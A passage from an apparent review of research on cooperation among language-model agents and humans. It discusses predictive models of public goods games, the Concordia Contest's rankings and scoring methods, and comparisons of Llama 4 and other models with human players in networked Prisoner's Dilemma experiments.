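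The best model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero, and it included every pairwise interaction between parameters. Its typical error was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the academics' average forecast and 6.4 for the laypeople's. The human forecasts were barely better than always guessing the first-wave average, which would have given an error of 6.6. None of the 553 forecasters beat the elastic net, although one layperson came very close.

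The academics were a weaker benchmark for the model than the word "experts" suggests. Only six were recruited because they had written papers on public goods games. The researchers did not pay the academics, who typically spent about half a minute on each forecast. With only 20 settings to predict, the interval for the model's lead over the academics narrowly included zero.

The elastic net's advantage also partly reflects hindsight. A neural network and a random forest had predicted slightly better in tests within the first wave, so a researcher choosing a model beforehand might have picked one of them. Their errors on the new settings were 5.8 and 5.4, still lower than those of either human crowd. The more cautious conclusion is that the patterns carry over to new games well enough for a model to learn something from them, but the size of the model's advantage is uncertain.

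Whether players could chat mattered most to the elastic net's predictions. Scrambling that information raised its error by 60%, compared with 18% for opt-in or opt-out framing and 11.5% for game length. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat, which qualifies the earlier finding about length. Opt-out framing helped when players could contribute any amount but hurt when they had to contribute all or nothing. The effect of a punishment relative to its cost, which researchers have studied much more, hardly improved the predictions.

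These results concern how well punishment works, so they don't contradict the orchard, where talking made little difference to how much fruit people preserved. They do show why relying on a result from a single setting is risky. Chat was the feature that mattered most here, so a researcher who compared people with agents only in games without it could not tell whether the gap between them would shrink or reverse once both could talk.

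In some games, each coin a player spent on rewarding another gave the recipient up to 1.5 coins, so players could create money by rewarding one another. One group of fifteen people used the chat to organise a ring of mutual rewards and scored 27 on the welfare scale, beyond what the designers had counted as full cooperation. The researchers excluded the group as an outlier, which is sensible for estimating averages, but its cooperation was arguably the most successful in the experiment.

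The participants were recruited online, the large majority through Prolific from the US, the UK or Canada. Alsobay and colleagues deliberately varied the game but not the population, and expect their models to predict less well elsewhere. The 16-city experiment supports this expectation, because a model trained on people who rarely punish generosity could badly overestimate the benefits of punishment in Athens or Muscat.

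All 360 conditions were also public goods games, in which each round starts with new coins and nothing can run out. The results therefore can't predict how people would treat an orchard or a forest, where the damage from one bad season can be permanent. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that there is "a large gap" between these games and real settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run an integrative experiment in the setting they care about.

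## One language model in many agent architectures: the Concordia Contest

GPT-4 played the orchard inside a single agent architecture, so its poor results could have come from the model or from the software around it. In the Concordia Contest, part of the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, Smith and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the software. Every agent ran on Google's Gemma 2, a small language model with 9 billion parameters, and teams submitted only the code around it. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents.

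Four researchers from Universidad de los Andes took part in the contest, including Chacon-Chamorro, who also worked on the orchard experiment. Alepruz, an agent from the university and the bank Bancolombia, tried to predict the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. It came ninth in the main ranking.

### The same rules with different partners

Concordia works like a tabletop role-playing game. An agent writes in ordinary language what it wants to do, and a game master, which also runs on a language model, determines what happens. According to *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which compares Concordia with reinforcement learning, the game master keeps the state of the world consistent, tells agents what they can observe, works out the effects of their actions and resolves conflicts between them.

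Like Melting Pot, the contest treats the rules and the other players as separate parts of a test. Smith and colleagues write an environment as

E = ⟨S, O, A, p⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, O is what the players can observe, and A is what they can do. The function p gives the probability of each next state and observation, given the current state and everyone's actions. The environment doesn't include the other players' strategies, which come in with the scenario:

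G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩

Here ρ is the strategy of the background players and m is the mode, either resident or visitor. The score s(G, π) is for one agent, π, in one scenario.

In resident mode, copies of the tested agent form the majority. If five workers are deciding whether to strike, the tested agent might control four of them while the fifth follows the background strategy. If the fifth always breaks the strike, the test shows whether the other four can keep cooperating despite a free rider. In visitor mode, the tested agent is in the minority. It might control one newcomer who joins four background workers, and the test shows whether it notices and adapts to their behaviour.

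By this classification, the orchard was a resident test, in which copies of one agent faced a single greedy bot. It does not show how a GPT-4 agent would behave on joining a group of people who already leave the last apple unpicked.

The two modes can also reward different behaviour. Two teams in the contest built agents that tried to detect copies of themselves, and one of these, Secret AIgent, used this to encourage cooperation among copies. Such an agent could do well as a resident and badly as a visitor, so its resident score would be weak evidence of how it treats strangers. The two agents came 20th and 23rd.

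### Five environments and 14 unseen scenarios

The designers wrote five environments and labelled each with the skills they expected it to require.

| Environment | What the players do | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Play a series of small games, with time to talk between them | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub Coordination | Try to meet friends at the same pub, although tastes differ and pubs can close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
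| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Strike for higher wages or keep earning | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, and win over the villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |

The small games in Reality Show include the Prisoner's Dilemma (a two-player social dilemma) and Stag Hunt, in which cooperating gives the best result only if the other player also cooperates. None of the five environments has a resource that regrows, so the contest doesn't test how agents manage a commons.

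During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, with new times, places, numbers of players and background players. Teams also could not see each character's memories and personality in advance. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society.

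However, the held-out scenarios came from the same five environments as the public ones, so the agents' designers knew what kinds of problems to expect, such as bargaining. The evaluation therefore tested whether agents could handle new partners and settings when the kind of problem was familiar. Holding out a whole environment, such as Labor Collective Action, would have been a harder test and more relevant to claims about cooperation in general.

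### Low scores and a strong baseline

To compare scenarios, Smith and colleagues rescaled the raw scores:

(score − lowest possible score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The average agent scored 0.426. The average was above 0.5 in several scenarios and approached 0.9 in one, but it was low in most. So the same model, inside the same 25 architectures, could look nearly perfect or poor depending on the scenario.

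A score of 0.426 doesn't mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points, exploiting a cooperator pays 5, and being exploited pays 0. If a score of 1 represents the most that one player can earn, two players who always cooperate each score only 0.6. Without scores from people or from a strategy known to be good, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.426 and 1 an agent could have closed.

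The average's standard error of 0.005 reflects how precisely the researchers measured these agents in these scenarios, and doesn't include uncertainty about other scenarios. If scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the standard error from 14 scenarios would be about 0.05 for scenarios of this kind in general, ten times the published figure.

The organisers also ran a baseline called the rational agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a March 2025 post announcing the results, reports that 15 submissions beat the best baseline. Smith and colleagues later compared every agent with the rational agent in a regression that controlled for scenario difficulty, and found that only five were reliably better. Most of the others were about as good as the baseline or significantly worse, although their designers had spent weeks adding features such as simulated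 emotions and predictions of other agents' beliefs.

### The ranking changed with the method and the partners

The main ranking used Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. Each agent has a rating that rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and beating a strong rival raises it more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale, an agent rated d points above another should win with probability

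1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

MegaMind, the top agent in the evaluation phase, had a rating of 1588, which implies that it would beat the lowest-rated agent 73% of the time, the rational agent 65% of the time, and the fifth-placed agent only 54% of the time. The order near the top could therefore easily change with a few more runs.

Elo also ignores the margin of victory, and a single rating can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Smith and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking with several other methods. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats more often than not. Ranked Pairs starts with the clearest victories and ignores any later result that would contradict them. An experimental method treats each run as a separate contest instead of averaging the runs first.

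The table shows how the five finalists and the baseline ranked among all 26 agents and then in the final, where these six played with one another. Tied agents share a rank.

| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Run by run | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
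| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 5 |

In Smith and colleagues' tables, only MegaMind is in the top three under every ranking method, although they write that the top three agents were consistently the strongest under all of them. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th in the evaluation phase, depending on which method was applied to the same results.

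The final shows how much an agent's ranking depends on its partners. MegaMind had led the field, but when its partners were the other finalists, it had the lowest Elo rating of the six, below the baseline. Part of that fall comes from the Elo method. By Copeland's count, MegaMind beat both the baseline and super_agent more often than not, and heavy losses to the top three could explain why Elo still placed it last. Copeland and the other voting methods ranked it fourth, which is a smaller but still clear fall.

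The agents' designs may explain this. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while taehun_cgcal looked for common ground among the other agents and also considered its own profit. Looking for common ground may work better with capable partners, but one final among six agents is weak evidence for that, especially since the two agents differ in many other ways.

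The effects of changing partners can be more predictable in a fully cooperative game. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. In preliminary results, teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two. Nobody gains by exploiting a teammate in Hanabi, so a stronger player helps the team. In Concordia's games, a player's best strategy depends on whether its partners will return a favour or take advantage of it.

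The appendix doesn't give each agent's rank in each scenario, which would be the most direct measure of how well cooperation generalises. An agent that comes fifth in every scenario might have a similar Elo rating to one that alternates between first and tenth, but only the consistent agent is a safe choice for a new setting. Smith and colleagues released the platform and the agents' code, so others could rerun the scenarios and calculate these ranks.

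### What made some scenarios harder

To find out which skills the agents lacked, the researchers used labels that the designers had attached to the environments before the contest. They fitted a regression suited to scores between 0 and 1, which estimates how much lower an agent scores when a scenario has a given label. The regression is hierarchical. It estimates a separate effect for each agent but pulls extreme estimates towards the average of all agents, so that a few lucky runs aren't mistaken for skill.

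Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues see this as a sign that the contest measures the cooperative skills it was meant to.

The labels overlap too much to support such specific conclusions. If each scenario took its labels from its environment, the researchers were trying to separate the effects of eight labels using only five environments. The label "following conventions" appears only in Reality Show, so its estimated negative effect could come from anything else that makes Reality Show difficult. Persuasion appears in every environment except Haggling, so its negative effect is hard to distinguish from Haggling being easier. The regression still produces an estimate for each label, but the estimates depend heavily on the regression's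 starting assumptions.

The low scores could also have other causes, such as stubborn background players or a maximum score that is almost impossible to reach. A better test would compare two versions of one scenario that differ only in whether they require a particular skill. For example, the other workers in the strike scenario could already be willing to join in one version, while the agent would have to persuade them in the other.

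The second analysis inferred each agent's ability profile from its performance on scenarios labelled by the abilities they require. For example, an agent that does badly when a scenario requires persuasion but well otherwise is given a low persuasion ability. By this analysis, persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the rational agent, while the lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

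Smith and colleagues tested the profiles by using them to predict held-out scores. The profiles predicted these better than guessing each agent's average score, but no better than an ordinary linear regression. For some agents, every method did worse than guessing the average. The published profiles include only agents for which the method explained at least 35% of the variation in the test scores. This filter is reasonable for describing those agents, but it excludes the ones whose behaviour didn't fit the labels.

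The profiles are also partly circular. The researchers kept only labels that were associated with lower scores, so every remaining label was bound to look like a difficulty. They also don't say whether they kept each scenario's runs together when splitting the data. If runs from one scenario appeared in both the training and test data, good predictions don't show that a profile would work for a new scenario.

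### High scores in development that didn't last

Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public development scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have overfitted by tuning their agents to peculiarities of the public scenarios.

Daily feedback makes this hard to avoid, even for a team that never writes a rule for a specific scenario. Suppose a team tries 30 equally good versions of an agent, and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the 30 will score about 10 points above its true level on average. If the team submits that version, its score will fall in the evaluation because the luck doesn't carry over. Contestants made 878 submission attempts in total and followed the public leaderboard closely, often adjusting their agents in response to the leading ones.

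Scores may have fallen for reasons other than overfitting. The evaluation deliberately included some background players who were unwilling to cooperate, which could have lowered any agent's score. In a survey after the contest, participants also complained that the organisers had changed the "evaluation model" partway through, which disrupted their earlier comparisons. Nobody tuned the rational agent to the leaderboard, so if its score fell as much as the teams' scores did, the evaluation was simply harder. Smith and colleagues don't report this comparison.

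The same problem can arise without a leaderboard. If a laboratory adjusts its agent's prompts until the agent plays sensibly in one orchard, it has also tuned the agent to that orchard, so the published score is a better guide to how the agent performs there than in a different orchard.

### How much the architecture matters

The contest agents all used the same model, so differences between them must come from the scaffolding or from chance. Five agents reliably beat the baseline and others were reliably worse, so scaffolding clearly affects how well Gemma 2 cooperates. But most teams made little or no improvement, and participants said the model's limits were their hardest problem. For example, agents lost track of their goals, or agreed to one thing in conversation and then did another.

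The contest can't show which features of an architecture help, because each team changed many things at once. Differences in engineering skill are also hard to separate from differences in design, and a good idea in a poorly debugged agent could easily have finished near the bottom. Teams that had tried other core ideas before settling on one finished 10th on average, compared with 22nd for those that hadn't.

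A contest with only one model also cannot show whether the model or the architecture matters more. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimated this for software-repair agents, using 166 public runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Most models had run in only one architecture, or scaffold, which makes the two effects almost impossible to separate. Bulut therefore concentrated on 35 runs in which every model had run in several scaffolds and every scaffold with several models. In these runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. These estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%.

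These percentages depend on which models are compared. The full set of runs spans almost three years of rapid progress, and this mix of old and new models increases the model's share. Among models of similar strength, the scaffold would account for more. The pairing of model and scaffold can also matter a great deal in individual cases. One company's scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but gave GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o scored 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

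Small parts of the architecture can have much larger effects in social games. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with a plain version of a strategic persona and 23% of the time with a descriptive version of the same persona. The largest difference between persona formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the software presented the game's history made a difference of at most 14 points for any model.

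The same change of persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, compared with 75 points when it played a copy of itself. Copies react to each other, so a slight change in one can grow over the rounds. Resident tests may therefore exaggerate differences between architectures, although for DeepSeek-V3.2 the persona had a smaller effect when copies played each other than against fixed strategies.

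The number of past rounds that agents can see can also affect how much they cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied this number for seven models in four games of up to 500 rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw two past rounds, but only 21% when it saw 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

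Liu and colleagues also replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so the agents were reacting to the history's content and not just to the prompt's length. One early betrayal can stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds and provoke further retaliation. The orchard agents carried memories through nine consecutive scenarios, so old conflicts or failures could have affected their later play similarly. But they retrieved selected memories instead of reading a complete record, and nobody has tested whether this helped or harmed their play.

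Even the effect of removing a component depends on the setting. In *NetworkGames* (2025), where agents play with their neighbours in a network, hiding the history between two players hardly changed cooperation, but hiding other neighbours' behaviour cut it from about 45% to 25%. Models also behave differently when a component is missing. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents gossip about one another in a game where each could pay to help a partner it would never meet again. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped, while GPT-4o Mini still helped 36% of the time.

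Changing the same component can greatly change one model's behaviour and barely affect another's, so it is risky to blame planning, reflection or memory in general for GPT-4's failure in the orchard. Even if switching off reflection saved the trees there, the result might not hold for other models.

### A small model and no human players

Smith and colleagues state that every player in the contest was simulated, and the only human data come from the survey of contestants. The agents' low scores show that they fell short of the theoretical maximum, but without a human baseline we can't tell whether they cooperated less well than people would. People might also score around 0.4 if the background players are stubborn enough.

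The agents also ran on a small model that was modest even by 2024 standards. Stronger models might not lose track of their goals, and might gain more or less from elaborate scaffolding. All the scenarios were in text, so they avoided the orchard's problem of turning pictures into sentences, but they did not test skills that depend on seeing or timing. Language models played the characters, controlled the world and assigned the scores, so a misjudgement by the game master could lower an agent's score.

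The designers' definition of cooperation is another limit. *Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement for entrants, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. In theory, Smith and colleagues would score an agent by how many players end up cooperating, but in practice they scored each agent's own returns, in games where an agent should do well only if it finds a way for others to gain too. The link between an agent's returns and other players' gains is weaker in the scenarios with uncooperative partners, where a high score may reflect self-protection. In Haggling, a merchant who drives a hard bargain can also outscore one who splits the gains equally.

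The forum post *why another round of prisoner’s dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* objects more broadly to tests of this kind, arguing that an agent's choices reveal little about its willingness to cooperate if it isn't competent enough to pursue a goal. A weak agent may cooperate only because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by cheating, and a more capable successor might notice. Cooperation is easy to recognise in simple games, but the results are hard to generalise. In complex games, it is hard to separate from general reasoning ability. The post recommends measuring specific properties, such as whether an agent keeps promises that are against its interests, in many different tasks. The contest's skill labels move towards this, but they describe whole environments rather than isolating individual properties.

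Researchers could use the released code to address several of these limits. They could run a handful of the submitted agents on three or four other models to see whether the best architectures for Gemma 2 are also the best for stronger models. People could also play the same scenarios, with the same game master and background players, by typing what they want to do. People and agents would then read the same descriptions and answer in the same form, which was not possible in the orchard experiment.

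## Matching the human average without matching human behaviour: the networked Prisoner's Dilemma

The Concordia Contest compared many agents but had no human players. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of 1,229 Spanish students who had played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network in 2011. Two of the researchers had worked on the original experiment, and the team reused its networks, payoffs and number of rounds.

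### The students' game

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 17- and 18-year-olds from 42 schools in Aragón. They placed 625 of them on a lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on an uneven network, where students had between 2 and 16. In each round, a student picked one of two colours, and the choice applied to all neighbours at once. The student then earned points from each neighbour:

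| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperates | 7 | 0 |
| Student defects | 10 | 0 |

A student with four cooperating neighbours earned 28 points by cooperating and 40 by defecting. The student earned nothing from a neighbour who defected, whichever choice they made, which makes this a mild version of the dilemma.

Students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, then played 59 more in which the software assigned them new neighbours each round. In the first part, cooperation started at about 60%, fell quickly to about 40% and settled near 30%. The curves for the two networks were almost identical, although many theorists had expected the uneven network to help cooperation.

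### One close match out of nine

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on the lattice with fixed neighbours. Each population was 625 copies of one model. The prompt told the agents to maximise their own earnings, and from the second round on it listed the choices and payoffs from the previous round.

The models differed widely. Qwen3 32B cooperated the most and was the second-closest match to the students, so most of the others presumably cooperated too little to match them. Llama 4 was the closest match. Its cooperation rate fell early and then levelled off, as the students' did, but typically differed from theirs by about 10 percentage points in any given round. The researchers used Llama 4 for nearly all their further tests.

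Choosing the model that best matches people and then reporting how closely it matches overstates how faithfully language models imitate people. Llama 4's average cooperation rate on the lattice was 7.7 percentage points below the students'. If nine models' average rates were each drawn at random between 0% and 100%, a given model would fall within 7.7 points of the students' average 15% of the time, but at least one of the nine would do so 78% of the time.

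A fairer test relies on data that were not used to make the choice. The other three conditions partly meet this requirement. The table gives average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| | Students | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours (used to pick the model) | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Lattice, shuffled neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
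| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Uneven network, shuffled neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

In the three new conditions, the averages differ by 4 to 9 points, so the selection alone doesn't explain why they roughly match. But all four conditions use the same game and students from the same region, so a different game or population would be a harder test.

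The selection weakens the main conclusion less because that conclusion is negative. Llama 4 had the best chance of resembling the students at the group level, and it still behaved differently from them as an individual player. Another of the nine models might have matched individuals better without matching the average, although Qwen3 32B also varied less than people did.

### Hundreds of nearly identical players

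On the lattice, students differed far more from one another than the Llama 4 agents did. Some students cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, and many in fewer than 20%.

Even identical players would differ a little by luck. If everyone cooperates with the same probability p in each of T rounds, independently, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ T)

With p = 0.291 and T = 51, this gives a standard deviation of 0.064, close to the 0.069 observed among the Llama 4 agents. Chance could therefore explain almost all the variation among them. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 for Llama 4 and 0.16 for the students.

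On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the spread in cooperation among Llama 4 agents was close to that among students. However, the agents had different numbers of neighbours, so they received different prompts and faced different surroundings. These differences may have created the spread among agents, whereas the number of neighbours had no clear effect on how much students cooperated. Plotting each agent's cooperation against its number of neighbours would show whether network position explains the agents' spread.

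The researchers also ranked the players in each population from least to most cooperative and averaged the differences in cooperation rate between players of equal rank. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, this distance was 0.101 between Llama 4 and the students. It was only 0.085 for a simulated population of identical players who cooperated at random, although this population had the advantage of being set to the students' average rate. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues infer from the low figure that chance could largely explain the variation among students. But chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.07, less than half of what they measured among the students.

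### How players responded to their neighbours

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that a student's next choice depended on their own last choice and on what their neighbours had done. If ρ is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round, the chance that a student on the lattice cooperated was roughly

- 0.457 + 0.122ρ after cooperating
- 0.350 − 0.149ρ after defecting

A student who had just cooperated cooperated again 46% of the time if no neighbours had cooperated, and 58% of the time if all of them had. For a student who had just defected, the chance of cooperating fell from 35% to 20% over the same range, as if the student saw cooperative neighbours as people to exploit. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

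Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours, but often more steeply than the students did, and not linearly. On the lattice, its response differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points after cooperating and 22 points after defecting. An agent that had just defected became more likely to cooperate when more of its neighbours had cooperated, the reverse of what students did. This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because on the uneven network, students who had just defected barely changed their likelihood of cooperating in response to their neighbours.

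Students and Llama 4 agents differed more in how often they repeated their previous choice. Students playing on the lattice did so 64% of the time, and Llama 4 agents 58% of the time. Because players in a long game switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as they switch back, the published averages imply that students who had just cooperated did so again about 51% of the time, and Llama 4 agents only 28% of the time. After defecting, both cooperated slightly less than 30% of the time, so on average a Llama 4 agent's last choice hardly affected its next one.

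Some of the students' persistence came from software that chose for anyone who took longer than 20 seconds. It made about 10% of decisions and repeated the student's last choice nine times out of ten. Without these moves, the 64% would be about 61%. Stable differences between students also contribute, because anyone who cooperated in the last round is more likely to be a cooperative person. These differences alone would raise the chance that a student who had just cooperated would do so again from 37% to about 43%. So the narrow spread among the Llama 4 agents and their lack of persistence are partly the same shortcoming.

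### Temperature, personas and random players

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried three ways of making the agents more varied. They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Drawing temperatures at random between 0 and 2 left the distribution of cooperation rates on the lattice much the same.

Personas made little difference either. The prompts described agents as high school students, gave their gender, or did both. These descriptions contain little detail, and describing every agent as a student can't make the agents differ from one another. The detailed strategic personas in Ye and colleagues' two-player games had much larger effects on some models.

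Lastly, the researchers replaced some of the agents with players who cooperated or defected at random with equal probability. This had some basis in the original experiment, which suggested that some students had played without a stable strategy. The researchers focused on a population with 20% random players, where the round-to-round changes matched the students' most closely. On the lattice, the correlation between the two sets of changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47. But the fit on other measures kept improving as random players replaced more and more of the agents. In this table, lower numbers mean a closer match to the lattice students.

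| Random players | Error in the group's cooperation rate | Distance between individual rates | Error in the response after cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.397 |
| 20% | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.255 |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.096 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| 90% | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.035 |

Random players cooperate 50% of the time, so adding them to a population that cooperates too little can raise the average, and having two kinds of player widens the spread. Random players also happen to fit the students' behaviour after cooperating. A random player who has just cooperated does so again half the time whatever the neighbours do, and the students' rate ranged only from 46% to 58%. But no mix came close to matching how the students responded after defecting. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that half the students were choosing at random, and the researchers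 warn against treating the random players as a correction that makes the model human-like.

### What happens when partners change

Another test of human-likeness is whether a model responds to changed conditions as people do. On both the lattice and the uneven network, students cooperated about 8 points less with shuffled neighbours than with fixed ones. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less with shuffled neighbours on the lattice but 5 points more on the uneven network.

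Both sides of this comparison have problems. The students always played the shuffled rounds second, after they had seen cooperation decline, and much of the difference comes from their optimistic start in the first part. The students also knew that their neighbours would change, but the published prompts for Llama 4 do not include this information. If the agents saw only the previous round, their input did not show which condition they were in.

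Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told their agents when partners would change. They tested five small open models in a two-player game of 100 rounds and used human data from an experiment published in 2022. In that experiment, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time with shuffled partners.

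| | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |

Falcon 7B's cooperation rate stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with shuffled partners. Gemma's cooperation rate fell by 5 points, the most of any model, while people's fell by almost 28.

Phi cooperated 39% of the time across the two conditions, close to the human average of 42%. Pooling the conditions would make Phi look like a good match for humans, even though it responded to the change in conditions in the opposite direction from them.

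Gao and Raffo seem to have run each model only once in each condition, so Phi's 22-point rise needs repeating. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because the agent's partner in the shuffled condition had no memory, whereas people in the human experiment could remember earlier rounds. A partner without memory can't return a favour or retaliate, which should give a player who wants points even less reason to cooperate. Most of the models cooperated anyway, and did well because their partners cooperated too. All five earned more than the average person did with shuffled partners, even though they imitated people poorly.

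### Do people cooperate more on fixed networks?

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people cooperate more on fixed networks than in well-mixed groups, where neighbours change every round, while LLMs do the reverse. The human result seems to conflict with the Spanish experiment's conclusion that networks have little influence on human cooperation.

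Han and colleagues took their human results from Rand, Nowak and colleagues, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, published in 2014. Players sat on a ring with k neighbours each. Cooperating cost c points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. The total cost was therefore k × c, and a single cooperating neighbour returned b. One such neighbour is enough to cover the cost if

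b/c > k

When this holds, clusters of cooperators can sustain themselves. With two neighbours and a ratio of 6, for example, a player gave up 20 points by cooperating and got back 60 from one cooperating neighbour. Among 109 people at Yale who played this version, cooperation stayed high on fixed networks and declined when neighbours changed. In an online experiment with 1,163 people, cooperation on fixed networks stabilised when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling when it didn't. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* describes simulated learners that behaved similarly. With two neighbours each, they cooperated more on fixed networks at a ratio of 6 but not at a ratio of 2.

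Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments found no benefit from networks because their payoffs failed this condition. That doesn't explain the result for the Spanish students, whose game met the condition. Under the version of the rule for general payoffs, the ratio for their game is (10 + 7) ÷ (10 − 7), or about 5.7, which is more than the four neighbours on the lattice.

Rand and colleagues offer two other explanations. The Spanish experiment had only one group per network, so it provides just two independent observations. Teenagers may also have experimented more, which breaks up clusters. The published figures fit this second explanation. When b/c was greater than k, cooperators in the online experiment whose neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection only 5% of the time. The formula for the lattice students puts their rate at 42%. But the frequent switching could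 also be a result of cooperation failing, so it doesn't prove that experimenting caused the failure.

Both human results can therefore be right for their own games and players, and there is no single human response to networks for a model to match. But unlike the people at Yale, GPT-4 cooperated more when neighbours changed. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents swung between higher and lower cooperation every other round, which human groups never did. An average over many rounds would hide those swings.

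GPT-4 responded to payoffs and to its neighbours' behaviour somewhat as people do, but not to shuffling. On fixed networks, it cooperated more when the benefits were high relative to the number of neighbours, as people did, and it nearly stopped cooperating when three of its four neighbours defected. Han and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that LLMs don't adjust to their surroundings.

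### Comparing level, spread and response

A comparison with a human baseline should cover the level of cooperation, the spread between individuals and groups, and the response to changed conditions.

How closely a model should match human results depends on how much human groups differ from one another. With fixed neighbours, the students on the two Spanish networks differed by about 4 points in average cooperation and by 0.01 in standard deviation. On the lattice, Llama 4 differed from the students by 8 points in average cooperation and by 0.10 in standard deviation. By this comparison, its average was a fair approximation, but its spread was far off. Two human groups allow only a rough comparison, so a new experiment should include several.

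Comparisons of the spread between players should subtract the variation due to chance, because short games can make identical players look different. In group games such as the orchard, the spread between groups also matters.

To test whether agents respond to a change as people do, researchers should change the same condition for both, describe it to both in the same way, and compare the effects. They should also vary the order in which people face the conditions, and choose the model on one set of conditions before testing it on another. The orchard experiment did change one condition for both people and agents, by letting only some groups talk.

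Matching the average level of cooperation may be enough for someone who only wants to predict that average in a game very like the one already tested. Anyone using agents to try out a new rule also needs them to respond to the rule as people do. A manager who used Llama 4 on the uneven network to decide whether to rotate people between teams would expect rotation to raise cooperation by 5 points, but cooperation among the students was 8 points lower.

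## How prompts and answer extraction change the apparent cooperativeness of a model

To compare a model with people, researchers have to choose how to describe the game and how to obtain an answer. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 121 two-player games. Llama's choices looked almost random when it had to answer with a single letter, but much more like people's when it had to reason first and a second model checked the reasoning.

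### A grid of 121 games

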